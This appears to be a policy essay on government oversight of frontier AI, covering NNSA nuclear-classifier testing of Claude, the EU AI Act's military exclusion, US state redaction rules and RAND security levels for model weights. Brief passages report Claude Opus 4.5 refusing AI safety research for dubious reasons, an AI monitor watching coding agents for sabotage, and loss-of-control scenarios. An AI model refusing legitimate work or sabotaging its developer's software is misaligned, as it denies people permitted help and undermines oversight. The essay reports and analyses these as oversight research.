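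Even a false-positive rate far below that would matter in practice, because almost all real conversations about nuclear topics are innocent. If one in 10,000 came from someone trying to build a weapon and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would flag about 100 conversations with students, engineers and newspaper readers for each real attempt.

When Anthropic ran the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic, it produced false alarms, flagging conversations that were only about events in the Middle East, where nuclear weapons were in the news. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified them as harmless. The classifier also flagged prompts from Anthropic's own red-teamers, who did not know it was running. Both results are encouraging but anecdotal, because Anthropic gave no count of flags, confirmed attempts or known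 misses in real traffic.

Anthropic called the test preliminary and acknowledged that the artificial prompts were clearer than real conversations. Someone who wanted a bomb would presumably disguise the request or spread it over many sessions. Anthropic also did not report whether the final figures came from new prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier. Reusing prompts would make the classifier look better than it is.

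### Whether there was a danger to filter

Heidy Khlaaf considers the project "security theater". She has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She told Gault (2025), in *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear Weapon*, that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that the classifier is therefore moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets.

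Her argument is plausible for exact data, such as measurements from weapons tests, which no model could guess, but it is weaker for design principles. The young physicists at Livermore produced a credible bomb design from public sources in the 1960s, and a model trained on much of the published scientific literature might reproduce some of that work. Knowing how far Claude got without the classifier would settle much of the disagreement. The NNSA's red-teamers presumably know this, but the result is secret.

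Nuclear specialists have a different reason to doubt that chatbots are the main worry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, held workshops with a Vienna disarmament centre in 2025. Its report on them, *Research Update* (January 2026), says that a would-be bomb-maker's main obstacle is getting high-quality nuclear material, and that hazardous knowledge matters less. The update suggests that it may be better to focus on the physical and computer security of nuclear sites than on what AI models can do.

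### Sharing with other companies

Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Forum so that any developer could build a similar safeguard with the NNSA, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The January update shows that the industry as a whole was still far from a common nuclear test. Experts at the workshops warned that progress on weapons risks was difficult without highly classified information. The Forum avoided this problem by studying the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities instead, and it listed tests that need no classified information as possible future work.

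Much of what a developer would need to know about threats and weak points at nuclear sites is sensitive or classified. The Forum called this a significant barrier to designing tests and deciding what level of ability counts as dangerous. It still thought nuclear security experts could describe credible threats to developers without revealing sensitive details, much as the NNSA had done for Anthropic.

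The Frontier Model Forum also restricts what it publishes. On its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* page, it warns that publications could spread dangerous information or draw attention to it, and promises to release material only after experts have reviewed it. Other companies may have received Anthropic's method privately, but none appears to have announced a nuclear classifier built from the NNSA's indicators. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the safeguard protects only Anthropic's users or the whole industry's.

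### The TRAINS taskforce

The government also set up a taskforce to organise such tests across agencies. In a national security memorandum in October 2024, President Biden told the Energy Department and others to test AI models in classified settings. On 20 November the US AI Safety Institute, a testing unit in the Commerce Department, announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce. The unit has since been renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2024), the standards institute that houses the unit, described the taskforce as a way to carry out the memorandum and expected more agencies to join.

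The taskforce's first members came from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health, according to the Department of Energy (2024). PNNL (2024) said when it joined that it was one of ten national laboratories taking part. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the taskforce would cover nuclear and radiological security, chemical and biological security, cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities.

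Much less is public about what TRAINS has done since. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models, and a software industry association welcomed the agreements in Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026). The DeepLearning.AI article *US to evaluate upcoming models* reported that TRAINS would assess models before release, and that the government had not disclosed the details of the agreements or what it would do about a bad result. NIST said the tests would focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It did not list nuclear weapons, perhaps because the NNSA already leads nuclear testing of frontier models for the whole government. TRAINS does not appear to have published any nuclear findings.

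The NNSA may also struggle to keep up with new models. In its application to the federal Technology Modernization Fund, published as *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure*, the agency acknowledged that its limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". It obtained $28.4 million from December 2025, to divide between AI testing, a wildfire-tracking system and software for radiation emergencies. The agency had the essential nuclear knowledge but was short of the money and secure computers that advocates of defence involvement often cite as strengths of such agencies.

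### The examiner as customer

The weapons laboratories also use AI models in their own work, which press coverage sometimes confuses with safety testing. Los Alamos National Laboratory agreed with OpenAI to install the company's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer that the laboratory then moved to a classified network. Scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia share the machine, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US National Laboratories*. By 28 August 2025, it was running OpenAI's o3 model (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025).

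The Venado deployment was meant to speed up national security research. Defense Daily's *Los Alamos Launches OpenAI Models on Venado Supercomputer* mentioned research into how the plutonium in the stockpile ages as one use. Neither OpenAI nor the laboratories presented the deployment as a safety test. A danger test examines what an outsider could get from a model and whether safeguards would prevent it, whereas the scientists on Venado are cleared users who want as much help as the model can give. They may well learn how capable the model is at weapons physics, which would be useful evidence about danger.

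ExecutiveGov reported that the NNSA had also issued a request for information on using AI to streamline nuclear weapons development, with responses due by 23 January 2026. Anthropic is also a supplier, and its *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise to empower scientists* describes a plan to give about 10,000 Livermore staff access to Claude for research that includes nuclear deterrence.

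An agency that depends on a company's product has some reason not to find it dangerous, and a company that wants contracts has some reason to accept secrecy about its test results. Nothing public suggests that either incentive influenced the NNSA's tests, but outsiders can't rule it out because they don't have the results.

A quarrel over military use then put the safety work at risk. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The dispute did not concern the classifier, but an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*) that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts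 with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology. Neither side appears to have announced what happened to the nuclear tests. Without the NNSA, Anthropic could keep running the classifier, but nobody at the company could tell whether the indicators still suited a newer model.

### What had to stay secret

The NNSA had good reasons to keep some things secret, and could not have helped otherwise. Its weapons knowledge had to stay classified, as did any answers from Claude that came close to it. Publishing the indicators or test prompts would help people write requests that the filter misses.

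They do not obviously cover the outcome of the tests. Announcing that a current model gives correct weapons advice would tell spies which one to question or steal. But Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are long out of date, and once a company has withdrawn a model, only someone who had stolen its weights could exploit a finding about it. The NNSA could probably say whether those models gave any significant help, how many experts tested them and for how long, without revealing anything about a bomb.

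Anthropic's publications on other weapons show how much detail a company can release about its tests. The system card, or test report, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) describes a trial in which seven chemists with doctorates planned a novel chemical agent with the model's help and three did so with only the internet. Anthropic reported that non-experts in such exercises got moderate help, and it listed the model's weaknesses, including arithmetic errors and over-optimistic plans. Outside critics can object that three people make a very small comparison group, but they don't have enough information to raise even that kind of objection to the nuclear tests.

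Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, assesses four categories of catastrophic risk: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. Nuclear weapons are not among them. The scarcity of nuclear material might justify the omission, as might reassuring results from the classified tests, but readers without a clearance cannot check those results.

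### Whether the method works for other dangers

Egan, Michaels and Withers published *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* in November 2025 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They argue that AI companies lack both the national security expertise and the commercial incentives to manage such risks. The nuclear work supports their claim about expertise. It is more ambiguous on incentives because Anthropic took part voluntarily, though they expect voluntary cooperation to weaken as openness costs companies more. They also note that a handful of companies hold the technical knowledge of advanced AI, while the government is trying to catch up. They want CAISI, a civilian body, to lead the government's work on AI risks, and they want Congress to receive regular reports.

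The NNSA's method depends on three conditions: officials know something important that the company does not, they can describe the warning signs without revealing the secret, and the danger is apparent from what a user asks. Nuclear weapons meet these conditions unusually well. Chemical and biological weapons meet them in part, although much of the relevant science is published and many of the experts work outside government.

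Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot stop it, hardly meets them. No government has decades of secret experience with AI systems that deceive their developers. Intelligence agencies know a good deal about human insiders who betray an organisation, and some of this may carry over, but the evidence about models comes from studying models. The warning signs also may not appear in a user's question, since a model might sabotage its developer's software during an ordinary programming task.

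Anthropic uses another AI model to monitor its staff's coding assistants for such behaviour. According to the February report, that model flagged about 10,000 items a week before further filtering. Anthropic needed no classified knowledge to build this system. The company also estimated that the equivalent of dozens of full-time outside researchers were looking for serious misbehaviour in its released models at any given time. Most of these researchers would lose access to the evidence if the government classified it.

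Government testers can still contribute. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model sometimes refused to help with AI safety research for dubious reasons. Anthropic had missed this, but the institute found it because it had early access and skilled testers. Anthropic published the finding in the model's system card.

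## Legal carve-outs: the EU AI Act's military exclusion and American redaction rules

Anthropic and the NNSA tested Claude by agreement, and either could have stopped at any time. The European Union, California and New York have since passed laws that require developers to assess or disclose the dangers of their AI. Each law has a national-security carve-out, a clause that exempts military, defence or national-security activity, or facts about it, from the law's ordinary duties. The EU's AI Act exempts whole activities, so a company that sells a surveillance system only to armies does not have to test or document it under the Act. The California and New York laws keep the developer's duties but let it redact particular facts before publishing.

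The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules apply in stages. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and regulates "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, border control and much police work. The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must manage its risks, check the training data, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that the system is accurate and secure. The Act distinguishes an AI system, the finished product that people use, from a general-purpose AI model, on which many products may run. A separate chapter sets out the duties of general-purpose model providers.

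### Article 2(3), phrase by phrase

The AI Act's military exclusion is in Article 2(3). Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope* reproduces it with the relevant recitals, the explanatory notes that precede the articles of an EU law. Courts use recitals to interpret an article but cannot use them to override it.

Under the first paragraph of Article 2(3), the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security, whatever type of entity they entrust with the work. This repeats the rule in the Treaty on European Union that national security is the sole responsibility of each member state. Because the paragraph does not contain the word "exclusively", an intelligence service could rely on it even when using a commercial product that banks also buy.

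The second paragraph excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as someone puts them on the market, brings them into service or uses them, "with or without modification exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Under the opening words, the exclusion depends on what someone does with the software, so the Act may cover the sale of a program but not a ministry's use of it. "With or without modification" means that the exclusion can apply even when the ministry uses a civilian product without adapting it for military use.

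The word "exclusively" is the main limit on the military exclusion. According to *Recital 24* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), a provider must comply with the Act if it markets one system both for an excluded purpose and for another, such as law enforcement. A defence system also comes under the Act if someone uses it for civilian, humanitarian, police or public-security work, even temporarily. But the limit is narrow because it applies to each sale or use separately. A system with thousands of civilian customers is still outside the Act when a defence ministry uses it for defence.

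The AI Act's military exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it includes private contractors. It depends on the purpose of the work, so a police unit that hunts foreign spies might qualify, while an army unit directing traffic would not.

A third paragraph deals with systems that have not been put on the market or into service in the EU but whose output is used there only for the excluded purposes. For example, an allied intelligence service could run such a system at home and send the results to a European ministry.

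No official has to certify that a purpose is exclusively military, and the Act sets up no register of excluded systems. A supplier and its customer can decide for themselves that the Act does not apply to them. They have some incentive to do so, since a company that breaks one of the Act's bans risks a fine of €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover.

### How national security entered the text

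The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 with a narrower exclusion, for systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. Later that year, Slovenia added national security to the exclusion while it chaired the Council, where national governments negotiate.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group in The Hague, opposed the addition together with seven other organisations. Their paper, *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), argued that the Act regulated products and left security policy to the states. It said the Act's requirements were basic, mostly that a system be accurate, robust and secure, and that dropping them would risk unreliable AI in very sensitive settings. The groups also doubted that anyone could identify a national-security system in advance, because a developer will not build separate tools for investigating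 a drug gang and a bomb threat. Their example was Pegasus, the spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. It was nominally a national-security product, but governments allegedly also used and abused it in law enforcement. ECNL wanted officials to justify each exemption as necessary and proportionate.

The paper also found the early drafts unclear about whether the exclusion covered a company that built a military system on its own initiative, and whether peacekeeping counted as a military purpose. The final wording settles the first question by applying the exclusion regardless of the type of entity, and probably settles the second by adding "defence".

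France pressed hardest for the wider exclusion, according to *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025), which analysed more than 100 documents from the ambassadors' closed meetings. On 18 November 2022 the French representative said that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. The Council's common position of December 2022 excluded national security, defence and military purposes, according to eucrim's *Council's Common Position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The European Parliament resisted until the final negotiations a year later. A Parliament source called it one of the toughest battles and said "we lost it". A leak revealed which governments had asked for what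 more than a year after the deal.

Maggiore and colleagues concluded that police with national-security concerns could now freely direct AI surveillance at climate protests. This seems too strong, because recital 24 keeps law enforcement and public security within the Act, and few protests threaten the state. The danger is that a police force could claim that a protest does, and nobody outside the force would have to approve the claim. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told the reporters that an exception from the Act does not make a practice lawful, since national constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches at the Vrije Universiteit Brussels, replied in effect that these protections mostly apply after a violation, and that the people affected are often unable to complain.

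### What the Court of Justice allows

On 6 October 2020 the EU Court of Justice issued two judgments about governments that had made telephone and internet companies keep their customers' data or hand it over. *Privacy International* concerned bulk data that British intelligence agencies had obtained from the companies, and *La Quadrature du Net* concerned French and Belgian rules on keeping data. The governments argued that national security placed their measures outside EU law.

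The Court disagreed, holding that a state may define its own security interests but cannot set EU law aside merely because it has a security purpose. EU law still applies when a state orders a private company to act in a field that EU law covers, while national law governs interception that the state carries out itself without imposing duties on companies.

The Court also defined national security as preventing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic structures or directly threaten its society, population or government, such as terrorism. The threat must be more serious and specific than the permanent risk of disorder or crime. In a 2022 Irish murder case, the judges refused to treat even very serious crime as a threat to national security. Where the threat is real, a government that orders companies to keep everyone's data must set a time limit and accept review by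 a court or an independent body.

Vogiatzoglou, a legal scholar at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that Article 2(3) contradicts these judgments because it extends the exclusion to private companies. She notes that the governments had already tried almost the same wording in 2021, in a draft regulation on electronic privacy. She considers that the Court's case law takes precedence over the AI Act, so a future ruling could narrow the exclusion.

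Her account of the governments' motive is convincing, but the conflict is less clear. In 2020 the governments were trying to escape an EU law that already covered the companies. In the AI Act, the EU's own legislature decided how far its law should reach, and a legislature may usually regulate less than it could. The Court seems more likely to read "national security purposes" narrowly than to strike the clause down. According to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission also insists on a narrow interpretation of the exclusions in its February 2025 guidelines on the banned practices. The Commission acknowledges in those guidelines, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), that they are not binding and that only the Court can settle the meaning of the Act. The Court does not appear to have ruled on Article 2(3) so far.

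Even with narrow wording, suppliers would struggle to apply the Court's distinction between national and public security. Vogiatzoglou observes that the former concerns severe threats that are present or foreseeable, while the latter concerns general and permanent ones. When a company sells a system, it cannot know which kind of threat its customer will face.

The governments obtained a similar exclusion in the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation, separate from the EU and larger. A country that joins the convention need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, as long as it respects international law, including human rights, and its own democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all. Vogiatzoglou finds this hard to justify, because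 the European Convention on Human Rights contains no such exclusion. But the convention does set a standard for national-security work, which Article 2(3) of the AI Act does not. People whose rights an exempt system violates can still bring a human-rights case, but only if they find out about the system.

### One model and three users

An invented example shows how the rules apply in sequence. A developer trains a large general-purpose model and sells the public a chatbot based on it. A contractor then builds the model into a system that compares drone footage and photographs with a list of suspected saboteurs. The contractor sells this system only to a defence ministry, which uses it to guard bases. The ministry later lends the system to a city police force, which uses it to search recorded street video for robbery suspects.

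While the developer is selling to the public, the Act applies in full. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since 2 August 2025, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and the power to fine model providers followed a year later. The developer must document the model, give other companies the information they need to build on it, and publish a summary of the training content. If the model carries "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, the developer must also test it with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer must also ensure that the chatbot's users are told they are dealing with a machine. The Commission's AI Office supervises both the model and the chatbot.

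The Act's rules on AI systems do not apply when the contractor sells its system to the ministry. Neither has to assess the system's risks, examine its training data or arrange human oversight under the Act, and even the Act's bans do not apply. Other law still does, including the law of war and national law. Vogiatzoglou reads the 2020 judgments as exempting only purely governmental handling of personal data, so EU data protection law may also bind the contractor. The ministry will also have its own standards. Emanuele Gambula of Lexify, a legal research group, said in *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) that procurement, certification and operational standards are "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. The public usually cannot see whether a system met them.

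When the police take over the system, it comes within the Act. Under Recital 24, the new user is responsible for compliance, and because the police have changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, they probably take on a provider's duties as well. They would have to produce the risk assessment, technical documentation and tests that the contractor did not need, assess the effect on fundamental rights, and register the system in a non-public section of the EU database. If they used it to identify people in live video, they would also be subject to the ban on real-time biometric identification in public places, which has exceptions for purposes such as finding certain victims or preventing an attack.

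Most of these police duties have not started yet. Lawmakers postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 (Mayer Brown, 2026). Under the amended dates, published on EUR-Lex, the high-risk duties for police uses begin on 2 December 2027. A public authority whose system is already in service by then has until 2 August 2030 to comply, so a police force that borrowed the ministry's system today could run it for over three and a half years before having to comply. The ban on live identification already applies. Lawmakers amended other parts of Article 2 in the same regulation but left Article 2(3) unchanged.

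Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital-rights group EDRi told Besliu that checking a system only when it enters civilian use is too late. By then regulators cannot fully examine how the developers gathered the data or what assumptions they built in. In the example, the police would have to document training data that the ministry may regard as secret. If they could not, the law would forbid them to use the system, but only a regulator who knew about the loan could enforce the ban.

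Nobody is responsible for monitoring such transfers. The European Defence Fund is paying €18 million towards FaRADAI, a project on AI for military settings where data is scarce, and €13.5 million towards EU-GUARDIAN, which automates responses to cyberattacks on military networks. Companies in both projects also develop technology with civilian uses. One of them, HENSOLDT, denied that its mission computers or military sensors had been used for civilian purposes. Besliu found that no EU institution has the authority to track these systems once the projects end.

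The contractor could have avoided the problem by offering the system to the police from the start, since it would then have had to comply before the first sale. Vogiatzoglou expects many companies to find products made only for national security unprofitable, because they would need a second version for everyone else. They could instead sell the compliant version to both. Since she wrote this in December 2024, European governments have been raising defence spending quickly, and a larger military market makes it easier to profit from a product that never has to meet the Act's requirements.

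### Whether the exclusion reaches models

Article 2(3) mentions only AI systems, while two later paragraphs of Article 2, which exclude scientific research and pre-release development, refer to "AI systems or AI models". The lawmakers therefore knew how to exclude models, and a literal reader would conclude that the military exclusion leaves the duties on general-purpose models intact. In the example, the ministry's purchase would not change the developer's duties to the AI Office for its public model.

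The case is harder when a developer supplies a model only to a defence ministry, perhaps a version of a public model without its usual refusals. On a literal reading, the developer has still put a model on the market, so the AI Office could demand evidence of its safety. The ministry would answer that the treaty reserves national security to the states, and that lawmakers' reasons for excluding military systems apply equally to military models. A court could accept either argument. If a ministry trains a model for itself and supplies it to nobody, the model probably never reaches the market, and the chapter would then not apply.

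Even if the literal reading prevails, the AI Office may not learn what happens in military use, because a developer can report only the incidents it knows about. When its model fails inside a military system, the Act does not require the ministry to tell the developer, and secrecy law may forbid it to. A hospital or an electricity company that uses the same model could then encounter the same fault without warning.

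### What regulators must keep to themselves

For AI that the Act does cover, Article 78 governs what officials may disclose. It has applied since August 2025 and, according to Holistic AI's *Article 78*, has not been amended since its adoption. Everyone who applies the Act must protect trade secrets and source code, the conduct of inspections and legal proceedings, public and national security interests, and classified information. Officials may request only the data they strictly need and must delete it when they no longer need it.

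Police, immigration and asylum authorities get stronger confidentiality protection. When they are the providers of certain high-risk systems, they keep the technical documentation on their own premises, and only regulators' staff with a suitable clearance may read it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 78*. Regulators in different countries may not exchange sensitive operational data about these authorities' work. If disclosing confidential information about police use of AI would endanger security, a regulator that received it from another must first consult that regulator and the police force concerned. These rules do not prevent regulators from issuing warnings.

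Article 78 keeps most of what a regulator collects from the public, and one critic, in Oxford Law Blogs (2025), saw a structural imbalance in favour of secrecy. The article does not make anything secret that was not already confidential, and a company is free to publish its own test results. When the AI Office finds that a company has broken the rules on systems, the Act requires it to publish the decision, including the names of the parties, the main content and any penalty.

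The Digital Omnibus also changed how equality bodies and similar authorities obtain documents created or kept under the Act. They must now ask the regulator, which has to give them access or get the documents from the company or agency that uses the system. They can still ask directly where other laws allow it. The regulator must act without undue delay, but if it is slow or cautious, the extra step could delay a discrimination case against a police force.

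The rules for models similarly give the regulator much more information than the public. Companies that signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice send the AI Office detailed safety reports. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and may remove sensitive parts.

### Redaction in California and New York

California chose almost the opposite arrangement. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they handle catastrophic risks and which outside standards they follow. When they release a new model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, and states whether outside evaluators took part. A system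 card can serve as this report.

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. They may also withhold information that another law forbids them to disclose, including classified information. A developer can redact a finding on national-security grounds even if no official has classified it.

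New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version, which brought the act closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Its grounds for redaction are essentially the same as California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a developer must describe the kind of information it has redacted, justify the redaction, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The firm considers the two states' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports identical.

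Readers can therefore tell that something has been redacted. Suppose a company's framework covers nuclear weapons and the NNSA has tested its model. The company would have to summarise the assessment in its report and mention the outside evaluator, but could remove the result. Readers would know that a test took place and that the company had withheld the result, and they could ask why. In Europe, nobody has to disclose even that a system covered by Article 2(3) exists.

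The developer judges its own redactions without needing an official to agree that a fact endangers national security, so a company embarrassed by a poor test result could describe it as a security matter. California requires the developer to explain a redaction publicly only as far as the reason for it permits, so the explanation may lack detail. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, but an official would first have to suspect a problem with a passage nobody outside the company has read. State lawyers are also unlikely to have the clearances or technical knowledge to dispute a claim about weapons.

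The version of New York's RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 went further, requiring developers to give the attorney general and the state's homeland security division access to unredacted safety documents, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). If that requirement survived the March amendment, both offices can compare the published documents with the unredacted ones. If it did not, the unredacted copy is mainly useful in a later investigation, and a developer may destroy it after five years.

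California requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and to send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These reports are exempt from the state's public records law, much as the federal exemptions protect company secrets.

California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government", and Morrison Foerster notes that New York uses the same definition. A developer that supplies the Pentagon therefore need not include the dangers of lawful military use in these assessments, however severe, and nobody has to note the omission. The exclusion covers the same kind of use as Article 2(3) but is much narrower, because the developer must still assess the same model for other dangers, such as theft, misuse by criminals or loss of control.

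### Sovereignty, secrecy and testing

Supporters of the European exclusion first cite sovereignty, because the member states never gave the EU responsibility for their national security. If the Act covered their armies, the Commission could take a government to court over a weapon, and the EU Court of Justice would make the final decision on how it must work. The lawmakers added in recital 24 that public international law is a better framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force, and that national-security work has its own operational needs and national rules.

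The other argument for the military exclusion is secrecy. Documentation for a high-risk system describes its accuracy, its known limits and how people might attack it. An enemy could use this information to defeat a military system, and each inspector or testing company that holds a copy makes a leak more likely.

The critics' best reply is that the exclusion removes the duty to test as well as the duty to disclose. The Act closely regulates systems that screen job applicants, but not military systems that could get someone shot by wrongly identifying them as a saboteur. International law governs how soldiers may use force, but it contains few specific rules on training data or error rates. Defence ministries may well test their systems more thoroughly than the Act would require, but the history of nuclear weapons safety shows that engineers inside a closed programme can understand a fault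 for years before anyone acts on it.

Operational secrecy does not require an exclusion as broad as Article 2(3), because Article 78 already offers a narrower way to protect secrets. Police forces must test and document their high-risk systems, but the documentation stays on their premises and only inspectors with security clearances can read it. A defence ministry could work under the same rule, with inspectors from its own country. Governments that wanted to protect military secrets could have accepted this, but not those that wanted to keep EU courts and regulators out of national security. Sovereignty therefore explains the breadth of the exclusion better than secrecy does.

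The NNSA needed secrecy to share knowledge that Anthropic lacked, but the military exclusion in Article 2(3) does not require defence ministries to share anything in return with developers or regulators, not even an unclassified warning about a fault in a model that civilians use. Member states can still require such warnings under their own laws and apply the Act's technical standards to their armed forces.

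## Proposals to guard AI developers like military programmes

California and New York assume that AI developers hold the important facts about their models, and require them to publish some of those facts. Several American proposals aim instead to stop foreign intelligence services from stealing what developers hold. Companies would guard AI laboratories as the military guards weapons programmes, and under some proposals the government would also classify the research.

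### What a foreign state could steal

Spies who get into an AI company can steal a model's weights or the methods its researchers used to build it. The weights give them more, because they can run the model without paying to train it. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI $78 million, and Google spent nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra, according to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) by RAND, a research organisation with long ties to the American military. Running a stolen copy would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. The thief could also remove the safeguards, and the developer could not monitor or withdraw the copy.

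Methods are harder to guard than model weights, because a frontier model's weights fill terabytes, while an engineer can remember a training technique and explain it in conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, notes that better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A country short of advanced chips would gain a great deal from stealing such methods.

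The public evidence of theft is patchy. In 2024 American prosecutors accused a Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of stealing AI code to use in China. The indictment, quoted in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), alleges that he pasted the files into a notes program on his work laptop, saved them as PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) reports that in 2023 a hacker with no known ties to a foreign government entered OpenAI's internal messaging and learned how its researchers designed models. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model had leaked irreversibly, but foreign spies do not appear to have caused either leak. There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing a frontier model's weights, though a competent intelligence service would try to hide such a theft.

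### RAND's five security levels

For its 2024 report RAND interviewed 32 experts, among them six government security specialists and eight senior security staff from frontier AI companies. It then defined five security levels by the attacker that each should stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs, including those who attack at random.
- Level 2 stops most professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort.
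- Level 3 stops criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees.
- Level 4 stops most routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies, which can each mount more than a hundred a year.
- Level 5 stops most of the few operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Google described its Gemini 2.5 model in 2025 as aligned with level 2, according to AI Frontiers.

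At level 5, a company would keep the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for the copies that serve customers. Nobody could approach the weights unsupervised, and guards would inspect devices rigorously and often. The company would make its own hardware and software or buy them from an extremely reliable source. An attacker would have to get through eight independent layers of security, twice as many as at level 4. The protection would match what the government requires for its most restricted Top Secret material. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach level 5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

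The experts disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought level 3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. The levels are therefore informed opinion, and nobody has tested them against a real attack of that kind.

An industry group, the SL5 Task Force, has since drafted a standard for level 5 with advice from OpenAI's security chief, Anthropic's deputy security chief and a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion, and that the company being defended is close to automating its own AI research. It aims to make level 5 achievable for companies by 2028 or 2029.

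Under the draft, buildings would follow the government's rules for a SCIF, the sealed type of room where officials read the most secret material. Shielding would block stray radio signals, and staff would enter through pairs of interlocking doors. The company would rate every job on a five-step scale and vet staff with a form modelled on the one for government clearances. Staff above the lower steps would have to report foreign contacts, and those higher still would also have to report their travel. At least two people with the highest rating would have to be in the secure areas at all times and escort anyone without that rating. The weights would be kept in "weight enclaves", whose outgoing connections would be physically too slow to carry a model away.

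To protect its methods, a company must control people more than machines. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose a scale for protecting methods. At level 4, a company would review what researchers publish and post on social media, restrict their foreign travel and require them to report relationships. At level 5, it would ban remote work on the most sensitive methods, might house researchers on site, and would bar anyone from working in more than one of the most secret compartments. Of the 20 specialists who contributed to the study's workshop, only one had expertise in AI research and one in AI safety, so the study is better evidence of how spies work than of how these rules would affect research.

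### What the government could add

*AI Security Priorities* (2026) argues for government help because a company that pays for extra security gets only part of the benefit, since much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. It adds that only the government has the counterintelligence powers and secure sites that Security Level 5 requires. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on securing model weights, proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, vetting and buildings in advance, so that companies could use them if the need arose.

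Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, studied seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They set out four options for AI:

- Congress could require high-risk developers to meet security standards and let a new institute in the Commerce Department inspect them and suspend their operations.
- Federal agencies could buy AI only from developers that meet a standard.
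- The industry could certify its own members.
- Companies could regulate themselves while the government shared intelligence, helped write standards, tested their defences and gave them access to its vetting programmes.

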